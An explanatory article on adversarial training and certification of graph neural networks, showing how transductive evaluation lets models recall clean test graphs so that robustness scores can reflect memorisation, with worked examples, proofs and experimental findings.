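# Memorisation and data leakage in adversarial training and certification

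## What a robustness score measures and what training may see

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep predicting correctly when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers measure it by training a model, attacking the test inputs and counting how many the model still classifies correctly. The count is useful only if the model would perform similarly on attacked inputs that it has not seen before. It may not do so if the unaltered test inputs were available during training, because the model may have stored those inputs, or answers for them, and the attack then changes nothing that the prediction depends on. Much of the evidence for this problem comes from models that classify the nodes of a graph, and a graph of five nodes is enough to introduce the terms.

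### Five papers and their citations

Suppose a graph has five research papers, A, B, C, D and T, as its nodes and the citations between them as its edges. A cites B, C cites D, and T cites both A and B. The task is to predict whether each paper is about databases or robotics. Each node has one feature, a number that summarises the paper's text. It is negative when database vocabulary is more common and positive when robotics vocabulary is. The feature is −0.8 for A, −0.5 for B, +0.9 for C and +0.6 for D. T is a database paper, but its text is ambiguous and its feature is +0.1, so it would be classified as robotics from its text alone.

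A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node from its own features and those of its neighbours. The simplest version averages these features and predicts databases if the result is below zero. For T the average is (0.1 − 0.8 − 0.5) / 3 = −0.4, so using its citations gives the correct prediction, databases, despite its ambiguous text.

Real GNNs do the same with longer feature vectors and adjustable weights. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the design that much of the later work on attacks uses, the graph convolutional network or GCN. Each of its layers computes

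$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node and starts as the features. $\tilde{A}$ is the table of edges, with an extra edge from every node to itself, and $\tilde{D}$ counts the edges at each node. The product of the three matrices takes a weighted combination over neighbours. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. With two layers, the prediction for T depends on papers up to two citations away.

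### Attacks and what they leave standing

An evasion attack changes the input after training to cause a wrong prediction. If an attacker deletes T's citation of A and adds a citation of C, the average for T becomes (0.1 − 0.5 + 0.9) / 3, or about +0.17. The prediction flips to robotics, although neither the model nor the text of T has changed.

The perturbation set $B(G)$ of a graph $G$ contains every version of $G$ that the attacker may choose. Researchers usually define it by a budget of changes, each of which adds or removes one edge. In a graph of five papers, which form ten pairs, a budget of one change gives 11 graphs, including the unchanged one, and a budget of two gives 56. On real data, a budget for the whole graph can let the attacker change far too much. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that 5% of the edges in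 Cora-ML, a citation graph, amounts to 798 changes, while the average paper has 5.68 edges. They therefore add a separate limit for each node.

A poisoning attack changes the data before training. The attacker might insert false citations between A and C, and whoever trains the model then fits its weights to them. The official taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (2025) also separates attacks in the training stage from attacks on a deployed model. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), which introduced Nettack, an early and still widely used attack on GNNs, explains how the two differ mathematically. In evasion the weights stay fixed at the values fitted to the clean graph, whereas in poisoning every candidate change leads to newly fitted weights, so the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another.

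Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack. Gosch and colleagues found that an ordinary GCN classified 79.9% of test papers correctly on Cora, a standard citation graph. Its accuracy fell to 59.1% when an attacker could change a number of edges equal to at most 10% of those around the test papers, and to 44.1% when the limit was 25%.

These figures depend on the strength of the attack. An attack searches $B(G)$ but may miss the most damaging graph, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual gradient-based search with an evolutionary one and reduced accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier attack. Because a weak attack can overstate robustness, researchers prefer adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test.

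A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same for every input in a stated perturbation set, so it does not depend on the attacker. For T and a budget of one change, the proof is a short calculation. Only four of the ten pairs involve T, and changing them one at a time gives averages of −0.2, −0.35, −0.075 and −0.15. All are below zero, so no single change can flip the prediction. No certificate is possible at a budget of two, because swapping A for C flips the prediction.

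A wrong prediction can also be certified, since the proof concerns only whether the prediction stays the same. Certified accuracy therefore counts the test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified at a stated size of change. Real graphs have too many possible changes to check one by one, so the proofs use other methods, such as a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input (randomized smoothing).

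### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training is training on inputs that are attacked anew at each step, so that the model minimises its worst-case loss. For a GNN the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde{G}\in B(G)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\ y_i\right)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $\tilde{G}$ is a changed graph from the perturbation set, and $f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i$ is the model's prediction for node $i$ on that graph. The node's true label is $y_i$, the loss $\ell$ is large when prediction and label disagree, and the sum runs over the $m$ labelled nodes. The inner part of the formula selects the permitted graph on which the current model does worst, and the outer part selects the weights that make this worst result as good as possible. No one can solve this problem exactly at realistic sizes, so training repeatedly attacks the current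 model and adjusts the weights a little on the attacked graph.

The formula does not specify which nodes belong to $G$. If $G$ includes the test nodes, training starts every attack from a clean copy of the inputs on which the researcher will later measure robustness.

### Two settings on the same graph

Suppose A and C are labelled in training, B and D are unlabelled, and T is the test paper. In the transductive setting, the training graph includes the test nodes but not their labels. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are added to the graph only after training.

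| | Transductive setting | Inductive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Texts of A, B, C, D and the citations among them | available in training | available in training |
| Labels of A and C | available in training | available in training |
| Text of T | available in training | added after training |
| T's citations of A and B | available in training | added after training |
| True label of T | withheld | withheld |

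In the transductive column, the model has already trained on data containing T's genuine citations when an evasion attack changes them. In the inductive column, the model only ever receives the attacker's version of T's citations.

The inductive setting still leaves some chance of recall. The citation between A and B is in the training graph either way, and a model that memorised it could undo a change to it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues raise this problem for edges with both ends in the training graph, and it is one reason their attack concentrates on edges that touch a node under attack. They also nest the data, with the training graph inside the validation graph and the validation graph inside the full test graph, so that model selection does not use test nodes either.

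Self-training widens the gap between the settings. It means training a second model on the first model's predictions for unlabelled data, which go by the name of pseudo-labels. On the five papers, the first model learns from A and C and then predicts a subject for B and D, and in the transductive setting for T too. The second model starts from scratch and treats all these predictions as labels. Combined with adversarial training, the objective becomes

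$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde{G}\in B(G)}\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, y_i\right)+\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i, f_{\theta'}(G)_i\right)\right\}$$

where $n$ is the number of all nodes and $f_{\theta'}$ is the first model. The two models receive different graphs: the second works on the attacked graph $\tilde{G}$, but its targets come from the first model's predictions on the clean graph $G$. For T the target is "databases", which the first model derived from the genuine citations. Training then penalises the second model whenever an attack moves T away from that answer. One way to satisfy the penalty is to use citations more cautiously in general. Another is to tie the text of T directly to "databases" and ignore the citations, which works for T and is no help with the next paper.

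### How Cora and CiteSeer came to be transductive

Cora has 2,708 papers in seven classes, and CiteSeer has 3,327 in six. The split researchers use comes from *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2016), which drew 20 papers per class as labelled data and 1,000 as test data and left the rest unlabelled. On Cora that makes 140 labels, about 5% of the papers. With so few labels, much of the useful information is in the unlabelled papers and their citations, and leaving the test papers out of the training graph would have lost some of it. Several older methods had to include them, because they learned a separate representation for each node and could predict nothing for a node outside the training graph.

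Yang and colleagues built a transductive and an inductive version of their method. On Cora, the transductive version reached 75.7% accuracy and the inductive one 61.2%, but on CiteSeer the inductive version was slightly more accurate, at 64.7% against 62.9%. Kipf and Welling reused the split and trained on the 20 labels per class and the features of every paper, including the test papers. *From Cluster Assumption to Graph Convolution* (2023) still follows this convention. It lists Cora and CiteSeer as transductive because all nodes are accessible during training, and uses Reddit, a social network of 232,965 nodes, for the inductive case.

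This is fine for measuring ordinary accuracy. A librarian who wants to fill in missing subjects in a fixed archive, for example, has the text of every paper from the start. It became a problem when researchers added evasion attacks to the same datasets. In 2018, Zügner and colleagues objected that an evasion attack with fixed weights is "not realistic" in transductive learning. They argued that if the test data take part in training, the model has to be retrained on the manipulated graph, which makes the attack a poisoning attack. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs evasion with the inductive setting and poisoning with the transductive one. Three of the four earlier benchmarks in its comparison had tested evasion transductively.

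The mismatch persists in current work. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, ran more than 453,000 experiments in the transductive setting. Each run trains a model on the clean graph, attacks a test node and records the result as evasion, then retrains on the changed graph and records that result as poisoning. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), on predicting sets of labels with a guaranteed hit rate, acknowledges that a defender could remember the clean graph but keeps the transductive setup, in line with earlier work. A technical reason for keeping it is that attacked test nodes also disturb the scores of the nodes that calibrate the guarantee, so the robust version of the method does not transfer easily to the inductive setting.

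A transductive test makes it possible for a model to recall the clean graph from training, but doesn't prove that it did. In the evasion tests of Ngo and colleagues on Cora, the strongest attack flipped a plain GCN's predictions for 32% of the chosen papers with a single edge change. This would be unlikely if the GCN had been restoring the clean graph from memory. Against GNNGuard, a defence that filters out edges between dissimilar nodes, no attack flipped more than 8.4%. The filter is a plausible explanation for the lower figure, but the transductive setting alone cannot rule out others.

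### Leakage, and what a model can store

Data leakage means using, in training or model selection, information about the test data that would not be available in the setting being simulated. The librarian with the fixed archive can legitimately use T's clean citations, but using them is leakage in a test that simulates papers arriving one by one, some of them already manipulated, because the defender would never have held the clean version. In security writing, the term can also mean the escape of private information from a model, as it does for NIST. Gosch and colleagues use it in the sense meant here, for information about clean test nodes that reaches the final model through pseudo-labels.

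A model may memorise leaked data. Memorisation here means that the model behaves correctly on an input because it stored that input, or a label for it, during training. GNNs are capable of this. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) reports that a small two-layer GCN with 16 hidden units, trained on Cora with random labels, reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training nodes. Random labels are unrelated to a paper's text or citations, so the GCN must have stored them. The experiment covers only nodes whose labels were in the training data, so it does not show how much a GNN retains about unlabelled test nodes.

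Models may be more likely to memorise unusual inputs. *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) added noise to the node features of whole graphs and measured how many of those graphs the model memorised. On one dataset, MUTAG, the memorisation rate rose from 2.2% at the lowest noise level to 33.3% at a medium level, but other datasets showed no steady rise.

What a model has stored about T determines what its score can look like:

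- If it has stored the clean input, meaning T's text and genuine citations, it can discard the attacked version and classify the stored one. Robust accuracy then equals clean accuracy, and papers that the model got wrong before the attack remain wrong.
- A stored true label yields the right answer under any attack and raises clean accuracy as well. The standard transductive split withholds test labels, so this requires a further fault, such as a labelled duplicate of a test item in the training data.
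- With a stored pseudo-label the model repeats the first model's answer, right or wrong. Robust accuracy can then come close to the first model's clean accuracy, even if the final model makes no use of the graph.

None of this is visible in the score. A model that weighs suspicious citations sensibly and a model that recognises T by its text can have the same robust accuracy on the same test set. They differ only on a paper whose clean version neither has seen. We therefore need to know when a high score reflects robustness rather than recall.

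## Proof that a model which stores the test inputs is perfectly robust

In the transductive setting, a model can achieve a perfect robustness score through recall alone. Gosch and colleagues proved this by constructing such a model. They take any trained GNN and put a memory in front of it that stores the clean graph from training. At test time, the memory discards whatever graph it receives and passes the stored graph to the GNN, so the attacker's changes never reach the GNN.

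If $f_\theta$ is the original GNN and $\tilde{f}_\theta$ is the same GNN with the memory in front (the wrapper, for short), the construction is a single rule:

$$\tilde{f}_\theta(\tilde{G}) = f_\theta(G)\quad\text{for every }\tilde{G}\in B(G)$$

The transductive setting allows this because the memory contains the features and edges of the test nodes, which training may use, but none of their labels. The model also does not have to detect attacks, since there is only one graph it could need to return.

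### Error under attack equals clean error

Suppose nodes 1 to $m$ have labels and nodes $m+1$ to $n$ are the test nodes. Let $\ell_{0/1}$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The number of errors on the clean graph, and the largest number that an attacker can cause, are

$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f)=\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\left(f(G)_i,y_i\right)\qquad \mathcal{L}_{adv}(f)=\max_{\tilde{G}\in B(G)}\ \sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\left(f(\tilde{G})_i,y_i\right)$$

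Adversarial training is meant to make $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ small. It cannot compute this loss because the test labels are withheld, so it minimises a similar loss on the labelled nodes.

Proposition 1 states that, for any GNN, the wrapper's errors under attack, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde{f}_\theta)$, and its errors on the clean graph, $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(\tilde{f}_\theta)$, are both equal to the clean errors of the original GNN, $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)$. The derivation for the errors under attack takes four lines:

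$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde{f}_\theta)&=\max_{\tilde{G}\in B(G)}\ \sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\left(\tilde{f}_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,y_i\right)\\
&=\max_{\tilde{G}\in B(G)}\ \sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\left(f_\theta(G)_i,y_i\right)\\
&=\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\left(f_\theta(G)_i,y_i\right)\\
&=\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition, and the second applies the wrapper's rule. The sum then no longer depends on $\tilde{G}$, so we can drop the maximum, which leaves the clean error of the original GNN. Applying the same rule to the unattacked graph gives $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(\tilde{f}_\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)$, which completes the proof.

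"Perfectly robust" thus means that an attack adds no errors, not that there are none.

### The wrapper solves the min-max problem

Proposition 2 compares the wrapper with everything that adversarial training could find. Suppose that $\theta^*$ are the weights with the fewest clean errors, and that $B(G)$ contains $G$ itself. Then no choice of weights, with or without a memory in front, leads to fewer errors under attack than the wrapper with $\theta^*$. For GNNs without a memory, this means

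$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta)\ \ge\ \mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*})$$

The left-hand side is the best result that any weights can achieve under attack without a memory. The proof goes as follows:

1. Since $G\in B(G)$, the attacker may leave the graph alone. The most damaging option cannot cause fewer errors than this one, so $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)\le\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta)$ for every $\theta$.
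2. The same holds for the minima: $\min_\theta\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)\le\min_\theta\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta)$. To see this, take the weights that do best under attack. Their clean errors are no more numerous than their errors under attack, and the minimum of the clean error is no larger than that.
3. By Proposition 1, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde{f}_\theta)$ equals $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)$ for every $\theta$. The two therefore have the same minimum, and both reach it at $\theta^*$. So the wrapper with these weights makes $\min_\theta\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta)$ errors under attack, and no other weights behind the memory can do better.
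4. By step 2, this number is at most $\min_\theta\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f_\theta)$, which gives the proposition.

So ordinary training and a copy of the graph solve a problem that otherwise requires a search over attacks inside a search over weights.

The assumption that $B(G)$ contains $G$ is mild. Gosch and colleagues note that all common perturbation sets let the attacker leave $G$ unchanged. Without this assumption, step 1 could fail, because the attacker would have to change $G$, and every allowed change might correct the model's mistakes.

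The assumption about $\theta^*$ is less realistic, since nobody can minimise errors on test labels they don't have. But if the weights from ordinary training make $\delta$ more clean errors than the minimum, the same steps show that the wrapper makes at most $\delta$ more errors under attack than the best model without a memory.

### An invented example with ten papers

The following graph of ten papers is invented. The model classifies papers with the averaging rule from the five-paper example, in which a negative average means databases and a positive one means robotics. Papers 1 and 2 are labelled databases and have a feature of −0.8, while papers 3 and 4 are labelled robotics and have a feature of +0.8. The other six are test papers with ambiguous texts, and each cites one labelled paper. The attacker may change up to two of the 45 possible edges, which gives 1,036 possible graphs. Suppose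 the attacker deletes the citations made by papers 5 and 8.

| Test paper | True subject | Feature | Cites | Average, clean graph | Average, attacked graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | databases | +0.1 | 1 | −0.35 | +0.10 |
| 6 | databases | +0.1 | 2 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 7 | databases | +0.1 | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 8 | robotics | −0.1 | 3 | +0.35 | −0.10 |
| 9 | robotics | −0.1 | 4 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
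| 10 | robotics | −0.1 | 1 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The rule makes one error on the clean graph, on paper 10, which cites a database paper, and three errors on the attacked graph. Two changes to the graph cannot result in more than three errors. A new link between two test papers moves their averages too little to change either prediction, so each changed prediction requires a change to a link with a labelled paper, which affects only one test paper.

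The wrapper restores the two citations and makes one error, the same as before the attack. This is an example of Proposition 1 with $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f)=1$, $\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f)=3$ and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}(\tilde{f})=1$.

For Proposition 2, suppose training can choose between this rule and one that uses only a paper's own text. Changing edges does not affect the text-only rule, but that rule gets all six test papers wrong. The best available result under attack without a memory is therefore three errors, while the wrapper around the averaging rule makes one error.

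### New nodes break the proof

Now suppose an eleventh paper arrives after training. It is a database paper with a feature of +0.1 that cites only paper 2, but the attacker deletes that citation before the model runs. The memory contains nothing about paper 11. If it returns the stored graph, the model has no node to classify, and if it passes paper 11 through as it arrived, the model wrongly predicts robotics.

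In the inductive setting, the error is an average over graphs that do not exist yet when training ends. Let $\mathcal{D}(G,y)$ be the distribution from which the later graph $G'$ and its labels $y'$ come, and let $I$ be the set of new nodes. The error under attack is

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(G',y')\sim\mathcal{D}(G,y)}\left[\max_{\tilde{G}'\in B(G')}\ \sum_{i\in I}\ell_{0/1}\left(f(\tilde{G}')_i,y'_i\right)\right]$$

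(Gosch and colleagues print the clean graph inside the loss, which must be a slip, because the maximum would then have nothing to vary.)

The proof of Proposition 1 fails at its second line, which replaces the prediction on $\tilde{G}'$ with the prediction on $G'$. This would require the memory to contain $G'$, but it contains only $G$, and the expectation runs over many possible versions of $G'$. Step 1 of the second proof still holds, so the clean error is still a lower limit on the error under attack, but a model that stores the training graph no longer reaches that limit.

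In the inductive setting, a model can still be perfectly robust to edge changes by ignoring edges. It then can't use the information they contain, whereas the wrapper keeps the GNN's full clean accuracy.

The transductive test is a special case of this formula. Gosch and colleagues observe that an evasion attack on a known graph is technically an inductive problem in which the attacker is the only source of change. Every difference from the stored graph is then malicious, so the best policy is to undo them all. When some of the differences are genuine, this policy wrongly undoes those too.

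How much a memory can still do depends on how the later graph relates to the stored one:

- If the graph only grows, the links between old nodes stay valid, and a memory can restore them. Eleven papers form 55 pairs, and the wrapper can repair the 45 that involve only stored papers. The averaging rule uses none of those 45 for paper 11, so here the memory gives no protection. A two-layer GCN also uses the citations of paper 2, and the memory would undo an attack on those.
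- If old nodes also gain and lose links, as accounts in a social network do, the memory erases genuine changes along with malicious ones.
- If the later graph is entirely new, with no nodes in common with the first, there is nothing to restore.

Inductive experiments usually use a growing graph, so the choice of attack matters. An attack that used its budget on links between old nodes could make a memorising model look robust even though the test nodes were absent from training. The attack of Akhondzadeh and colleagues largely avoids this problem because it concentrates on edges at the nodes under attack.

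### Poisoning removes the clean copy

The wrapper also relies on the graph being clean at training time and attacked only afterwards. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before training, so the wrapper stores the attacked graph. If $\tilde{G}$ is the poisoned graph and $\tilde{\theta}$ are the weights fitted to it, the wrapper returns $f_{\tilde{\theta}}(\tilde{G})$ for every input.

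In the ten-paper example, suppose the attacker deletes the citations of papers 5 and 8 before training, and the averaging rule stays the same. The memory now stores a graph without these citations, and the wrapper makes three errors instead of one. If a librarian later supplied the correct citations, the wrapper would overwrite them with the poisoned version and still make three errors.

The transductive setting suits the study of poisoning because the defender has all the nodes in training but no clean version of them to memorise. A defender with an old backup could compare the clean and poisoned versions, but researchers testing poisoning normally assume that no backup exists.

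### Looking up the nearest image

The argument also applies to images, provided the model can identify which stored test image the attacker started from. This condition is unnecessary for a graph benchmark, which has only one test graph, but an image benchmark has thousands of test images.

The usual attack on images may change every pixel value by at most a radius $\varepsilon$. The matching distance between two images, written $d$, is the largest difference in any single pixel value. Suppose that someone has stored all the test images with their labels and classifies each incoming image by the label of the nearest stored one. Let $x$ be a test image, $x'$ its attacked version and $z$ any stored image with a different label. If $d(x,z)>2\varepsilon$, the triangle inequality gives

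$$d(x',z)\ \ge\ d(x,z)-d(x,x')\ >\ 2\varepsilon-\varepsilon\ =\ \varepsilon\ \ge\ d(x',x)$$

The attacked image is thus closer to its own original than to any stored image with a different label. The nearest stored image is either the original or another image with the same label, so the lookup returns the correct label in both cases. If all differently labelled images are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the lookup has 100% robust accuracy.

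A model that stores the test images without their labels can work similarly by passing the stored image nearest to the input to an ordinary classifier. The gap of $2\varepsilon$ must then hold between stored images that the classifier assigns to different classes. Robust accuracy equals the classifier's clean accuracy, as with the graph wrapper.

Real images seem to satisfy the condition easily. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The usual attack radius is 0.031, so the lookup needs a gap of more than 0.062. The closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, and the closest test and training images from different classes are 0.220 apart. Both distances are more than three times the required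 gap. A test image attacked within the usual radius therefore stays at least 0.189 away from every training image of another class.

These figures don't include the distance between test images with different labels, which the lookup also depends on. This distance is unlikely to be an exception, because the test set has a fifth as many images as the training set, and so about one twenty-fifth as many pairs that could be very close. Other datasets do have exceptions. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a one and once as a five, so no classifier can get both right, even one that stores the images.

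Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues also trained neural networks with access to the test set, as a proof of concept. This gave 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, while the same training method, with somewhat different settings, reached 41.75% without the test images. So a network of standard design can learn something equivalent to the lookup.

The paper instead uses these results to argue that accuracy and robustness are compatible. It proves that if whole classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier exists that is accurate and robust up to radius $r$. This classifier measures the distance to the nearest image that could belong to each class, whereas the lookup measures the distance only to the images it has stored. For a new photograph of a dog, the nearest stored image may well be a cat. The measured gap of 0.220 ensures that no stored cat is very close to the new dog, but the nearest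 stored dog may be even further away.

### Is a fixed graph a realistic case?

Someone could object that some graphs are fixed and fully known, and that the wrapper is a good defence for them. For example, if someone tampers with the file of the librarian's fixed archive, restoring the stored copy is the right response.

This is true, but the librarian then has no use for a robust GNN. The librarian can compare the file with a trusted copy and undo any difference. An even simpler option is to run an ordinary GNN once on the clean graph and keep the list of predictions, which no later change to the citations can affect. This also works where the graph is too large or too confidential to keep, since the list has only one entry per paper. A high robustness score in this situation reflects the quality of the copy and does not measure how the model would handle a paper from outside the archive.

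Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to evasion attacks is most relevant when the data can also change naturally, because a defender must then accept genuine changes and resist malicious ones without being told which is which. The propositions don't cover that case.

A second reason for doubt is that the wrapper is artificial. Researchers do not put a memory in front of their GNNs, and a GCN with a few thousand weights has no obvious place to store a graph and no instruction to retrieve it. The propositions show that a model can reach the best possible transductive score without learning anything about attacks, so the score alone is not sufficient evidence that a model has learned to resist them. They do not show that trained models memorise, and only experiments can establish whether a particular model resembles the wrapper. At least one model, an adversarially trained GPRGNN, does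 come close. A GPRGNN is a GNN that learns how much weight to give to nearer and more distant neighbours.

Proposition 2 does give a reason to expect some resemblance. No solution scores better than the wrapper's, so training that minimises errors under attack on a known graph does not steer a model away from it. Training may therefore move a model towards that solution, but only if the model is flexible enough to approximate it.

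### Robust beyond the point where the answer changes

The wrapper's behaviour is also wrong, because it keeps its prediction after every change, including changes that ought to alter it. Suppose paper 5 in the invented example cites paper 3 instead of paper 1, which is within the budget of two changes. Its only link is now to a robotics paper, and its text leans slightly towards robotics, but the wrapper still predicts databases.

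Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, call this over-robustness. Their definition uses a reference classifier $g$, which stands for the correct answer given the graph. A changed graph $\tilde{G}\in B(G)$ is an over-robust example for a model $f$ at node $v$ if

$$f(G)_v=g(G)_v,\qquad g(\tilde{G})_v\neq g(G)_v,\qquad f(\tilde{G})_v=f(G)_v$$

In words, the model's prediction is correct on the clean graph and stays the same when the change alters the correct answer. For an adversarial example, the prediction is also correct on the clean graph, but the change alters the prediction and not the correct answer.

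The wrapper meets the third condition for every graph in $B(G)$. It therefore has no adversarial examples, and at every node it classified correctly on the clean graph, each permitted change that alters the correct answer is an over-robust example. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a constant classifier, which gives the same answer for every input. Neither model can lose points on the ordinary robustness score, because the original label counts as correct throughout $B(G)$.

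The "correct answer" in the definition is the most probable class given the available graph, so it can change when an attacker alters the graph. If an attacker falsifies the citations of a database paper, it is still a database paper. But a classifier without a clean copy of the graph receives only the falsified one, which may make robotics the more probable answer. Requiring a model to keep the original label anyway means requiring it to recover information that the graph no longer contains, and memorising the clean graph is one of the few ways to do that.

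#### Measuring it on synthetic graphs

For real papers, nobody knows the exact probability of each subject given the text and citations. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues therefore generated artificial graphs from the contextual stochastic block model, whose probabilities are known. It assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability and draws its features from a bell curve centred on a point that depends on the class. It then links two nodes with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, values chosen to match Cora. A parameter $K$ sets the distance between the centres in standard deviations, and so determines how informative the features are.

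Because the recipe is known, the most probable class of any node can be calculated exactly. The Bayes classifier, which always picks this class, serves as the reference $g$ because no classifier can have a lower expected error. At $K=0.5$ it classifies 59.0% of nodes correctly using only the features and 90.3% using the links as well. In the experiments, which were inductive, the researchers trained each GNN on a graph of 1,000 nodes and then added a new node to classify, repeating this last step 1,000 times for each graph.

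They first examined the perturbation sets. At $K=1$, linking a new node to three nodes of the other class changed its most probable class in 46.8% of cases. With a budget equal to the node's number of links plus two, this rose to 99.4%. A model that resisted every attack with three changes would therefore misclassify almost half of the nodes after those changes.

Next, they calculated how much of the measured robustness of a GNN is over-robustness. They counted how many changes each prediction withstands, relative to the node's number of links, and then counted again with only the changes that do not alter the Bayes classifier's answer. For a GCN at $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to the number of links, 30.3% of the measured robustness disappeared in the second count under a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. Under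 Nettack, which flips predictions with fewer changes, the share was 11.4%.

For a classifier that never changes its prediction within the budget, the undesirable share of measured robustness under the weak attack reached 43% at $K=0.1$, where the features are almost useless. The experiments did not include a memorising wrapper, but it also never changes its prediction, so its undesirable share on such graphs would probably be similar. The usual scoring would even rank a wrapper around the Bayes classifier above the Bayes classifier itself, because the score counts an error each time the Bayes classifier changes its answer to reflect changed evidence.

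This anomaly disappears if one penalises over-robust examples as well as adversarial ones. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues prove that the Bayes classifier then minimises both kinds of robustness error and the ordinary error for a newly added node, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They also found that combining existing GNNs' predictions with the known labels of nearby nodes partly remedies over-robustness. For the GCN at $K=0.5$, this reduced the over-robust share from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy.

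The evidence from real graphs is less direct because they have no reference classifier. On an inductive version of Cora-ML, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues linked each test paper to papers from one other class until a GCN changed its prediction. For papers that started with a single link, the median was more than ten added links. The GCN typically kept its original prediction for such a paper even when at least ten of the paper's eleven or so links went to the wrong class.

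## Experiments on adversarial training of graph neural networks

Early research on adversarial training for GNNs used the transductive setting. Gosch and colleagues list eight such studies, published between 2019 and 2022, all of which included the clean test nodes in the training graph. Four cover attacks on edges, two cover attacks on node features and two cover both. Only two, both by Kaidi Xu and colleagues (2019 and 2020), directly train on the min-max objective for changes to edges. A model that memorised the training graph could get a perfect score in such a test, so the reported gains may have come from the clean test data rather than from adversarial training.

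### Four ways to train the same GCN

Xu and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarial training made a GCN more robust. Their method also included self-training, so the gain could have come from either. Gosch and colleagues separated the two by training a GCN on Cora in four ways:

- normal training on the labelled papers
- adversarial training on the labelled papers
- self-training, where the final model also learns the pseudo-labels, but always on the clean graph
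- self-training combined with adversarial training, where the final model learns labels and pseudo-labels on attacked graphs

They trained on 20 labelled papers per class, validated on another 20 per class, and tested on the rest. Test papers therefore made up about nine-tenths of the graph, and pseudo-labels outnumbered true labels by more than fifteen to one.

The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), with a budget of 10% of the edges. PGD treats every possible edge change as a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no choice. It repeatedly raises the numbers that increase the model's loss and scales them back to fit the budget. Finally, it uses the numbers as probabilities to draw several attacked graphs and keeps the most damaging one.

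Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone could leave the GCN less robust than normal training did, and adding it to self-training improved robust accuracy only slightly. The pattern was the same for other GNN designs, a training budget of 5%, and CiteSeer.

Adversarial training therefore contributed little to the gain that Xu and colleagues reported. Gosch and colleagues attribute the benefit of self-training to leakage through the pseudo-labels, but self-training also gives the final model many more training examples, which could make it more robust even on papers that neither model has seen. This experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because nearly all the pseudo-labels belong to test papers.

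### A model that ignores citations

Better evidence of leakage comes from a second experiment, in which Gosch and colleagues replaced the GCN with a GPRGNN. A GPRGNN first processes each paper's text without using the graph and then combines the results across citations:

$$\text{prediction}=\text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat{L}^k H\right),\qquad H=\text{MLP}(X)$$

Here $X$ holds the papers' features, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary neural network that processes each paper separately. $\hat{L}$ is the same normalised table of edges that a GCN uses, so $\hat{L}^k$ passes information along $k$ citations. The softmax turns the scores into class probabilities. Training adjusts the weights $\gamma_0,\dots,\gamma_K$, with $K=10$ in these experiments. If $\gamma_0$ is 1 and the others are 0, the model ignores citations and classifies each paper from its text. A GCN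 can't do this, because its layers always mix in the neighbours in fixed proportions.

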